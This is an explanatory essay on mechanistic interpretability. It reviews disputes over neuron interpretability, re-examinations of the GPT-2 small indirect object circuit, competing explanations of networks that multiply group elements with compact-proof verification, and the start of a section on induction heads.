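Simulation is the most demanding of these, because a vague description is not enough to predict the right values at the right words. The 95% score on detection is less impressive than it looks, because a description such as "Colorado" easily separates a passage about Denver from a random passage. Telling Colorado from Utah would be a harder test. The simulation score covers only strong activations, but Tigges and colleagues find that these contribute most to the model's predictions. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%.

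As a baseline, they also apply their analysis of what neurons do to random directions, which are arbitrary mixes of neurons. If the procedure found equally few and equally tidy roles for these mixes, the tidiness would come from the procedure. This check matters especially for recursive generalization, where an imaginative agent could find a theme in almost anything.

Shone and Dunlap support part of the case with a different method. They looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output, and found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases.

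A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), compared neurons with simple baselines on the practical task of detecting harmful text. Neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### The replies

雷峰网 reports that an OpenAI researcher called the essay an important moment in the history of science within about a day after it appeared. The companion paper came out nearly four weeks after that remark. Others objected to the essay, including Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center. Newsroom America quotes him as writing that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

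Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, because knowing what each neuron responds to is a small part of knowing how thousands of them produce an answer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. No one can follow an explanation with 286,000 parts, even if every one of those neurons has a clear label.

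The same study qualifies Goodfire's sparsity result. Tigges and colleagues had left out the shared expert, which processes every token. Including it raises the share of active neurons their model keeps under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12%. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

Another objection concerns the choice of texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, arguing that a powerful theory predicts what happens in novel situations and does not only explain familiar ones. The post calls for tests on gibberish, patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself, strings known to make models malfunction, and prompts designed to defeat safety training. It reports no such tests, so it questions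 how far the descriptions generalise but does not show that they fail.

### What remains of superposition

The toy-model results do not depend on the car circuit, because researchers chose the features and could see directly how the networks stored them. But these results show only what networks do when features are rare and training rewards keeping them all. The car circuit had seemed to show a working image model doing the same thing, so without it there is less evidence that the toy-model results apply to working models.

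Cammarata's experiment with ten neurons does not refute the toy models either. Curves appear in nearly every photograph, and sharing a number causes the most error when features are common. A network trained to name objects can also discard fine distinctions between curves, whereas the toy models were trained to reconstruct their whole input. A better test would shrink a layer that detects many rare things.

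Other evidence also remains. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used a sparse autoencoder to split some of the same network's polysemantic neurons into more specific features. Cammarata disputes what such results mean. According to 雷峰网, he found that features extracted this way respond more broadly than the original neurons.

Even if every neuron represented only one concept, a model could still have superposition elsewhere. Each neuron in a transformer adds a fixed pattern to the list of numbers that the layers pass along, and the model has far more neurons than that list has entries. The patterns therefore can't all be independent, so they must overlap. Cammarata disputes only that networks combine unrelated concepts in single neurons.

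The car circuit was only one of the reasons the field abandoned neurons. Shone and Dunlap list others, including automated descriptions that fitted poorly, descriptions that changed with the dataset, and facts that seemed to be spread over many neurons. These observations showed that neurons were hard to read but didn't explain why. The car circuit offered an explanation, which researchers accepted for six years although its discoverers had found only one example and had not shown the step that made it superposition. One of those discoverers eventually reported the error. Any other researcher could have looked for the missing step, since InceptionV1's weights were public.

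## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The indirect object circuit is another founding example, and outside researchers have tested it far more often than the car circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The right completion is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", rather than "John", the subject. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

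A person could solve the task in three steps: find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and say the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out this procedure, and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Layers (0 to 11) | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | 2, 4 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
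| Duplicate token | 3 | 0, 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | Do the same job by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | At the last word, steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | 9, 10 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 10, 11 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
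| Backup name mover | 8 | 9 to 11 | Take over when the name movers are off |

### How the heads got their roles

Wang and colleagues used a technique they call path patching to work backwards from the output, first to the name movers, then to the heads that direct their attention, and so on. Path patching changes only the signal that one head sends to a chosen destination and holds the other heads fixed. The replacement signal comes from running the model on the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats.

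The researchers also tested several of the heads' roles separately. To check that name movers copy names, they passed the model's representation of a name through each head's weights. The same name was among the top five output words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its position. Wang and colleagues reversed or scrambled each signal and found that a simple sum describes the results:

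$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

Here $P$ is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed. $T$ is 1 if the name signal is intact, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is reversed. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. The model then predicts "John" over "Mary" about as strongly as it used to predict "Mary" over "John". The formula summarises the six measurements it came from rather than predicting new cases, but it shows that position matters more than the name itself.

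Wang and colleagues were surprised to find backup heads. When they switched off all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads changed their behaviour to compensate. They kept the eight backup heads with the largest effects, using a cut-off they call arbitrary. Only four of these behave much like name movers under normal conditions. Wang and colleagues guess that the backup behaviour comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity.

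### The original checks

Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average and left the neurons running as normal. The logit difference was then 0.46 lower than the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's score. But a 13-head circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, so faithfulness alone was no reason to prefer the larger circuit.

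Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. If a circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should damage both equally. The 26-head circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them, while the simpler circuit did badly. They then searched for the most damaging sets, one head at a time. With some of these sets removed, the circuit's score and the model's differed by as much as 3.09, almost the circuit's entire score. The simpler circuit did about as badly.

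The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. Removing any of the 26 heads changed the score by at least 1% of the full model's score, but Wang and colleagues chose which other heads to remove first in each case. Two backup heads barely reached 1%, even with all the name movers and negative heads removed.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. They admit that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary",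 which their account does not cover.

### What the 87% depends on

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* recalculated the score with other reasonable settings. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. The test closest to their hypothesis ablates individual connections at the positions the circuit specifies, and it gave a median score well over 100%. The score was lower when the ablation used activations from a single other sentence instead of average activations, and also when it was applied at every position in the sentence.

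The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives substantially higher scores for their circuit too. Scores also vary widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so even when the average is good, the circuit does not match the model on many prompts.

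Some of these choices change the task the circuit has to perform. Replacing activations with their averages preserves the information that a name should come next, because that is true of every sentence in the set. Setting them to zero removes this information, so the circuit must also include the components that make the model output a name. Neither choice is wrong, but a score means little unless the researcher specifies the task.

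### Formal tests of the circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the informal criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from a known program, and these passed all three of the strictest tests. The indirect object circuit failed all three:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other. They were not.
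- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the performance of the rest of the model should be unrelated to that of the full model. Some relation remained.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added for comparison. Some connections failed this, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the total with little effect on faithfulness.

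The last result is consistent with the original minimality check, which tested heads rather than connections, and tested them after removing other heads. Failing such strict tests also doesn't make the circuit arbitrary. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, though even a random circuit that large will usually lack some connection the task needs.

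### Several explanations for one behaviour

These tests measure how good one circuit is, but they do not show whether others would do as well. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets researchers' standards. Méloux and colleagues showed that the usual standards do not guarantee identifiability, because many circuits fitted perfectly in their small XOR networks, and each had many interpretations.

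They also tried the opposite procedure, proposing an algorithm first and then looking for it in the network. An algorithm passes only if changing one of its steps always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. They tested two different algorithms for XOR on one network. Both passed perfectly, and together they could be matched to the network in 159 different ways, so the stricter causal test did not restore a unique answer.

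This result does not apply directly to GPT-2 small, because no one can list every circuit in it. In August 2026, Mahale asked the more practical question of whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would reach the same conclusion. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how their systems work, and Mahale argues that a circuit is useful as evidence only if a second analyst would file a compatible statement.

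### 15,840 ways to find the circuit

Mahale settled the plan before running the main experiment. The experiment varied seven analytic choices on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with every option taken from published software. One scoring objective crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then summarized each circuit in a short statement of where most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it spreads.

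Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. With nine possible statements, the most disagreement possible was about 89%. The commonest statement, with 41.1% of the total, described a widespread circuit in the early layers. The next, with 28.5%, described a sparse circuit in the late layers. No single choice accounts for most of the disagreement, as Mahale found by comparing only combinations that shared a setting:

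| Choice held fixed | Pairs still disagreeing |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Objective for scoring connections | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Source of corrupted activations | 70.9% |
| Prompt format | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 73.1% |

Mahale also compared the circuits directly with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

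$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If circuit A contains connections 1, 2, 3 and 4, and circuit B contains 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two of the six distinct connections, so $J$ = 2/6, or about 0.33. Identical circuits score 1. Mahale's median pair scored 0.04, which for two circuits of 200 connections each would mean sharing about 15.

However, the index also falls when circuits differ in size. A circuit of 10 connections that lies inside one of 1,000 scores 0.01, although the two don't conflict. Mahale's circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Based on the sizes Mahale reports, one circuit is at least 25 times the size of the other in nearly half of all pairs, so those pairs could not have scored above 0.04. The median is therefore weak evidence that the circuits conflict.

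Circuit size also affects the disagreement about layers. The early-layer statement came from all the circuits with 10,000 connections, while the late-layer statement describes sparse circuits. The 2022 account has steps at both ends of the model, with duplicate token heads in layers 0 and 3 and name movers in layers 9 and 10, so a statement that names only one part of the model leaves out some of these steps.

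Circuit size distorts the main result, so Mahale also reports a version that controls for it. When the statement gives only the layers and the circuits compared are of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagree. This is the best measure of how far the choice of method changes the answer, and it exceeds the 20% limit Mahale set in advance. Random sets of connections of the same sizes disagree more often, in 38.2% of pairs, so the discovered circuits do carry information about the model. The comparison with random sets works best for small circuits, because random sets of 1,000 or more connections touch every component and always produce the same statement.

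The study is also limited to one model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on a second model but had not yet run it. The size threshold left 52.3% of the combinations without a circuit. One metric lost 0.3% of its combinations and another lost 77.9%, so a single metric accounts for just over half of the surviving results.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

If discovery methods pick different parts of one redundant mechanism, analysts could report different circuits without disagreeing about how the model works. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found evidence for this in June 2026. It studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to predict D. The circuits the researchers made for common words looked different from those they made for rare words.

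They then tested each circuit on the other groups of words. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. A core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal activations between word groups showed that the representations were interchangeable. As a control, they trained small transformers to use two different rules and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. Their method detected that difference, so it can find separate mechanisms where they exist.

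Mahale's reply is a test of function. It records which prompts each circuit gets right and compares the lists. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts on average, but some agreement happens by chance, so Mahale used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts it:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement. Two circuits that are each right half the time agree on 50% of prompts by chance, so if they agree on 52%, kappa is 0.02 / 0.50, or 0.04. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015 overall, and Mahale concludes that they are not functionally interchangeable.

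This only partly answers the objection. Accuracy varied with circuit size, from 51% to 95%. At 51%, a circuit is hardly better than a guess between two names, and its errors reveal little about how the model does the task. Two incomplete copies of one mechanism could also fail on different prompts because each lacks a different piece. Mahale did not test whether connections from one circuit improve another, which would be necessary to separate these possibilities. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran that test, but not on the indirect object task.

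The opposite error, treating two mechanisms as one circuit, is also possible. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed prompts from two tasks that a larger model handles differently: arithmetic and recalling which object is in which box. The arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Yet a single circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, because it contained parts of both mechanisms.

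Rai and colleagues suspect that the indirect object task is also a mixture. They wrote versions of it that differed in grammar, number of people or type of name, and tested seven pairs of versions in GPT-2 small. In six pairs, only one version's circuit also worked on the other version, and in the seventh neither did. They propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses that need further testing.

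### Resampling and certification

The simplest proposed fix is to report how much a circuit changes when the prompts change. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recommend the bootstrap. A researcher draws a new set of prompts from the original set, allowing repeats, finds the circuit again, and does this at least 100 times. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits measures their stability. The three researchers tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Across three models and three tasks, including the indirect object task, the average was 0.561.

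The approximations in discovery tools are only part of the cause. The researchers calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small and found that the effect often varied between prompts by about half its average. More prompts would make the average more precise, but if several circuits fit equally well, even unlimited data would not solve the problem of identifiability.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go further and offer a guarantee. Their method deletes each prompt with probability $p$, runs an ordinary discovery tool on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a connection only if the connection appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and leaves out those on which the runs disagree. With 99.9% confidence, the circuit then stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to $r$ prompts, where

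$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With $p$ = 0.6 and $\tau$ = 0.95, Anani and colleagues' default settings for image models, the formula gives 1.17 before rounding, so the guarantee covers a single change. To cover five changes at the same $\tau$, the method would have to delete about 89% of the data in each run. On the indirect object task, certified circuits reached the same perfect accuracy as ordinary ones with 58% fewer connections. They still kept about 13% of the model's connections, far too many for a person to follow one by one.

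Both repairs deal with the choice of prompts, but in Mahale's experiment the seed that selects the prompts made the least difference of the seven choices. A certified circuit could still change with a different metric or type of ablation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard therefore also ask researchers to report how their results change with such settings. Mahale proposes that analysts list every defensible setting and report what share of them supports the claim. The most common claim about GPT-2 small had 41.1% support, below the 80% required by the most lenient standard Mahale considered.

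### What remains of the 2022 account

The re-examinations mostly tested which connections belong to the circuit, and did much less to test what the main heads do. The evidence that name movers copy names comes directly from their weights, so it doesn't depend on the choice of ablation or on which parts are counted as the circuit. The rise in errors when both names repeat still supports the claim that the model relies on detecting duplicates.

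Later work that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* summarises supports the broader picture. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they removed important heads from a model, others compensated, as the backup heads do. In 2024 Curt Tigges and colleagues followed the indirect object task through the training of several Pythia models and found that the algorithm stayed stable while individual heads changed. However, a 2026 analysis by Franco and colleagues found that although name movers keep their general role across sentence templates, the signals they carry can be entirely different.

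The list of 26 heads has fared worse as a definition of the circuit. Some of the circuit's connections are unnecessary, other parts of the model can perform some of the same functions, and the 87% score applies to only one way of measuring. Wang and colleagues had already reported that the circuit failed the completeness search, and outside researchers used the public model and code to find most of the other problems.

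Wang and colleagues' original explanation was incomplete. They did not work out why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do or how the induction heads produce a position signal, and they left the model's neurons out of the circuit. Switching off the neurons in any one layer after the first did little harm, but switching them off in all those layers together changed the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so the model ranked "John" higher.

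## Three explanations of networks that multiply group elements

Small networks that do arithmetic are easier to study than GPT-2 small, because mathematicians already know several ways to do the calculation, while nobody knows in advance which algorithm GPT-2 small should use to find an indirect object. Even so, two papers that Lan and colleagues cite in arguing for auditing standards give contradictory explanations of this kind of network. A third paper reconciled much of the two accounts and also tested explanations by turning them into proofs.

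### Adding on a clock face

On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine is two o'clock. Modular addition works the same way with any number of hours. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, and explained it by rotations. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, summarise the explanation. The network turns the two numbers $a$ and $b$ into angles, adds the angles, and scores each possible answer $c$ with a sum of cosines:

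$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k 2\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Every cosine peaks at the right answer, $c = a + b$, but a single cosine barely separates it from some wrong answers. For $k = 1$, an answer that is off by one still gets 99.8% of the top score. The network therefore combines cosines with several values of $k$, called frequencies.

Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that similar networks can use a different algorithm. They called the rotation algorithm the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. A Pizza network treats the two numbers as arrows from the centre of the clock face and adds the arrows instead of the angles. The combined arrow points along the line halfway between the two numbers, and it gets shorter the further apart they are. On a 12-hour clock, the arrows for 3 and 9 cancel out, which leaves no answer at that frequency. At twice the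 frequency, 3 and 9 land on the same spot, so the network can use one frequency for pairs that cancel out at another. The finding weakened some researchers' hope that similar networks would learn similar circuits from the same data.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded one network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues' published collection. In both, a group of neurons with the same frequency arranged the inputs on the flat disc that adding arrows produces. They also trained hundreds of new networks, in which the two designs were almost indistinguishable. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. Their proof assumes that each neuron in the first layer receives one simple wave from each input, an assumption that earlier experiments support.

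This changes the middle step of the rotation explanation. The final scores are still highest for $a + b$, but their strength also depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are.

### Shuffling five objects

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the hours on a clock with addition. The rule must be associative, one element must leave every other unchanged, and each element must have an inverse that undoes it. The ways of shuffling five objects form a group of 120 elements. Combining two shuffles means doing one and then the other, and the order matters, unlike in addition. Chughtai and colleagues chose shuffles as their main case because every finite group is contained in some group of shuffles.

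The network takes two shuffles as input and must output their combination. Each shuffle is one of 120, so there are 14,400 possible inputs, few enough to check them all. The network has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on the first shuffle to a number that depends on the second. It outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, a rule called ReLU, and that output raises or lowers the scores of the 120 possible answers.

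### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai and colleagues claimed the network multiplies matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. The "sign" representation of shuffles uses single numbers, 1 for a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The "standard" representation uses 4×4 matrices. If five points, one for each object, are spaced evenly on a sphere in four dimensions, every shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the points in the same way. Both representations are irreducible, meaning they do not break down into smaller ones.

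On this account, the network looks up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each answer by

$$\text{score}(c) = \operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. It is largest when the three matrices multiply to the identity, which happens when $c$ is the right answer. The rotations in modular addition are a special case, because a 2×2 matrix can describe a rotation.

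Chughtai and colleagues gave extensive evidence for their explanation. The sign and standard representations alone explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. The input weights used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly as many as the two representations need. The researchers also recovered the product of the standard matrices from the neurons almost perfectly. This product accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the relevant neurons, but removing it raised the network's loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than random guessing. They found the same pattern in seven groups and two kinds of network, although the representations each network used varied with the random seed.

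In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same set-up and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. They claimed that the neurons sort shuffles into cosets. For example, 24 of the 120 shuffles leave the object in position 5 where it is. These 24 form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the whole. Its cosets divide all 120 shuffles into five sets of 24, according to where each shuffle puts that object.

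One of their example neurons checks whether the combined shuffle moves an object from position 5 to position 1. It adds two numbers:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the first shuffle moves the object in position 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Where the second shuffle gets the object for position 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If both entries come from the same column, they cancel and the neuron stays off. Otherwise the total is not zero. The neuron fires if the total is positive, and a partner neuron with the signs reversed fires if it is negative. When either fires, the object in position 5 has not gone to position 1. Together, 25 such checks identify every shuffle.

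Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on shuffles of five objects. Removing the neurons that did not follow the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks. The researchers also tested the prediction that reversing the sign of both numbers would do no harm, because a total of zero stays zero, but that reversing only one would greatly reduce accuracy. Accuracy was 100% with both signs reversed and 0% with only one reversed. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, so that one neuron could respond to both positive and negative totals, lowered the loss even further, which the matrix account does not predict.

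Both papers were convincing partly because the two algorithms give nearly the same scores, so no one could tell from the final scores alone which algorithm produced them. With the 25 checks above, an answer scores higher the more objects it sends to the right place. The trace of a standard matrix measures the same thing, because it equals the number of objects a shuffle leaves in place, minus one. For the right answer, all five objects match and the trace is 4. For an answer off by one swap, three match and the trace is 2.

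### How the neurons combine

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, looked for structure that both papers had missed. In the weights for the standard representation they found the five points on the sphere. Each neuron belongs to a pair of points, $b$ and $b'$, so a full set takes 25 neurons, and all of them share a direction $a$. For inputs $x$ and $y$, the set gives each answer $z$ the score

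$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top \rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\, b' \cdot \max\left(0,\; a^\top (b - b')\right)$$

Here $x^{-1}$ is the shuffle that undoes $x$. The shuffle $x^{-1} z\, y^{-1}$ moves nothing if $z$ is the right answer and moves at least two points otherwise.

The last factor is a fixed weight for each pair, and it is zero when $b$ and $b'$ are the same point. With the points at distance 1 from the centre, the factor before it is 1 if $b'$ lands on $b$ and −1/4 if it doesn't. For the right answer, no point moves, so every pair of different points adds a quarter of its weight to the score. For a wrong answer, some points land on others, and those pairs subtract their full weight instead, so no wrong answer can score higher than the right one.

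The inputs appear in the formula only through $x^{-1} z\, y^{-1}$, so a network that follows the formula treats all 14,400 inputs alike, apart from relabelling the answers.

Each neuron's response to $x$ depends only on where $x^{-1}$ moves one point, so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found. It is also a mixture of the entries of $\rho(x)$, as Chughtai and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues prove that any set of neuron weights with both properties must have this form. So both earlier papers described individual neurons correctly but did not show how they combine. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the ReLU step works. Stander and colleagues did not say which numbers a neuron should assign to its cosets, and some choices would ruin the network's accuracy.

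The new account also explains why networks in the 2023 results learned the standard representation far more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The other representation needs at least ten points, and so 100 neurons instead of 25. Across all the representations of this group, networks most often learn the ones that need the fewest points.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

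Wu and colleagues tested the accounts with compact proofs, a method that Jason Gross and colleagues introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A program called a verifier receives a network's weights and an explanation of them, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. One trivial verifier runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. Another always returns 0%, which is a valid minimum but gives no information. A good explanation should let a verifier guarantee a high accuracy in less time than it takes to try every input.

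The verifier for the new account works in four steps:

1. It builds an ideal network that follows the formula exactly, using the explanation's labels for each neuron.
2. It finds the ideal network's margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one. One run is enough, because this network treats all inputs alike.
3. For each input, it calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that margin.
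4. It counts the inputs on which the margin exceeds the limit. Their share of all inputs is the guaranteed accuracy.

Suppose the ideal network favours the right answer by 10 points, and the real network's deviations can reduce this by at most 6. The real network must then favour the right answer too. If the limit were 12, the real network might still be right, but the verifier couldn't count that input. A false explanation therefore lowers the guaranteed accuracy but never makes the guarantee wrong.

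### The results on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to combine shuffles of five objects. The coset account gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for every network. The new account gave a guaranteed minimum of 50.4% on average, and at least 95% for 45 of the networks. Computing the new guarantee took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input.

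The average combines guarantees close to 100% for about half the networks with guarantees of zero for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 45 networks do not fit their explanation. In some of these, the neurons do not share one direction $a$, and in others, some pairs of points have no neuron. The other 55 networks had an average guarantee of 91.7%. All 100 networks showed the patterns from the two earlier papers, so a researcher who checked only for those patterns would have thought one explanation covered them all.

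The coset account's zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu and colleagues wrote the verifier themselves and acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. A more damaging result is that Stander and colleagues' interventions gave results in the same direction when repeated on a network that the coset account cannot describe. Passing those tests was therefore not strong evidence for the account.

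Critics of interpretability can find support in this dispute. Two peer-reviewed papers, both supported by ablations, contradicted each other about a network with one hidden layer. The best explanation so far fails on nearly half of the networks, and its guarantee has no practical use because trying every input takes about two seconds. But the dispute also led to a better explanation and a stricter test, and the test exposed gaps in its creators' own explanation. The researchers involved also did not protect their earlier claims. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions, and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of giving offence.

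### Extensions and larger networks

Later work has supported parts of the account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation. It also proves that the neuron's output weights become proportional to the product of its two sets of input weights, as Wu and colleagues had observed in trained networks. The proof replaces ReLU with squaring and assumes that the network trains on every possible input. The paper's explanation of how the neurons combine is complete only for groups in which the order of multiplication does not matter, such as the hours on a clock under addition.

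*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes approximate cosets in modular addition too. They are approximate because a clock with a prime number of hours, such as 113, has only trivial subgroups, and so no useful exact cosets. According to the paper, networks of both the Clock and Pizza designs approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to work out a number from its remainders after division by several different numbers.

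Compact proofs would be more useful for networks with too many inputs to try. In *40* (Filan, 2025), a podcast interview, Gross estimated that trying every input takes about a minute for a network that picks the largest of four numbers. Doing the same for the largest of twenty would take about as much computing as training GPT-4. But larger networks contain more noise, meaning small contributions that mostly cancel out. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all favor the wrong answer, and Gross and colleagues found that these errors compound. Gross suggested retraining networks to suppress the noise. He was also supervising an attempt to build proofs from crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on all of a model's layers at once. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares interpretability methods by the virtues of a good explanation, calls compact proofs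 a gold standard but says that nobody yet knows how to scale them to much larger models.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sets a different numerical test. The challenge in its *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks released in January 2026, is to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights. The estimate should be as accurate as one from running the network on random inputs with the same amount of compute. It doesn't have to be guaranteed, but random sampling takes much less compute than the exhaustive test that compact proofs have to beat.

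The largest of these networks that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Another has 432 and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers, but substantial work has explained only some of its 16 neurons. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described networks of this size as remarkably hard to interpret fully. The shuffling network has about 46,000 weights linking its neurons to inputs and answers, roughly a hundred times as many as the 432-parameter network has in total. Researchers got further with it because they already knew from group theory which patterns to look for.

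## Induction heads and in-context learning

Researchers at Anthropic first worked out how induction heads operate in a very small transformer, with two layers of attention heads and no neurons. They then proposed that the same mechanism explains much of what large language models do with a prompt, but this proposal has held up less well than their account of the mechanism.

An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, the head raises the score of B. Suppose a model splits the name "Dursleys" into two tokens, "Durs" and "leys". Completing the name takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token to the token after it, so the activations at "leys" record that "Durs" came before. When "Durs" appears again, the induction head finds the position with that record, attends to "leys" and raises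 its score. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that the model cannot have memorised.

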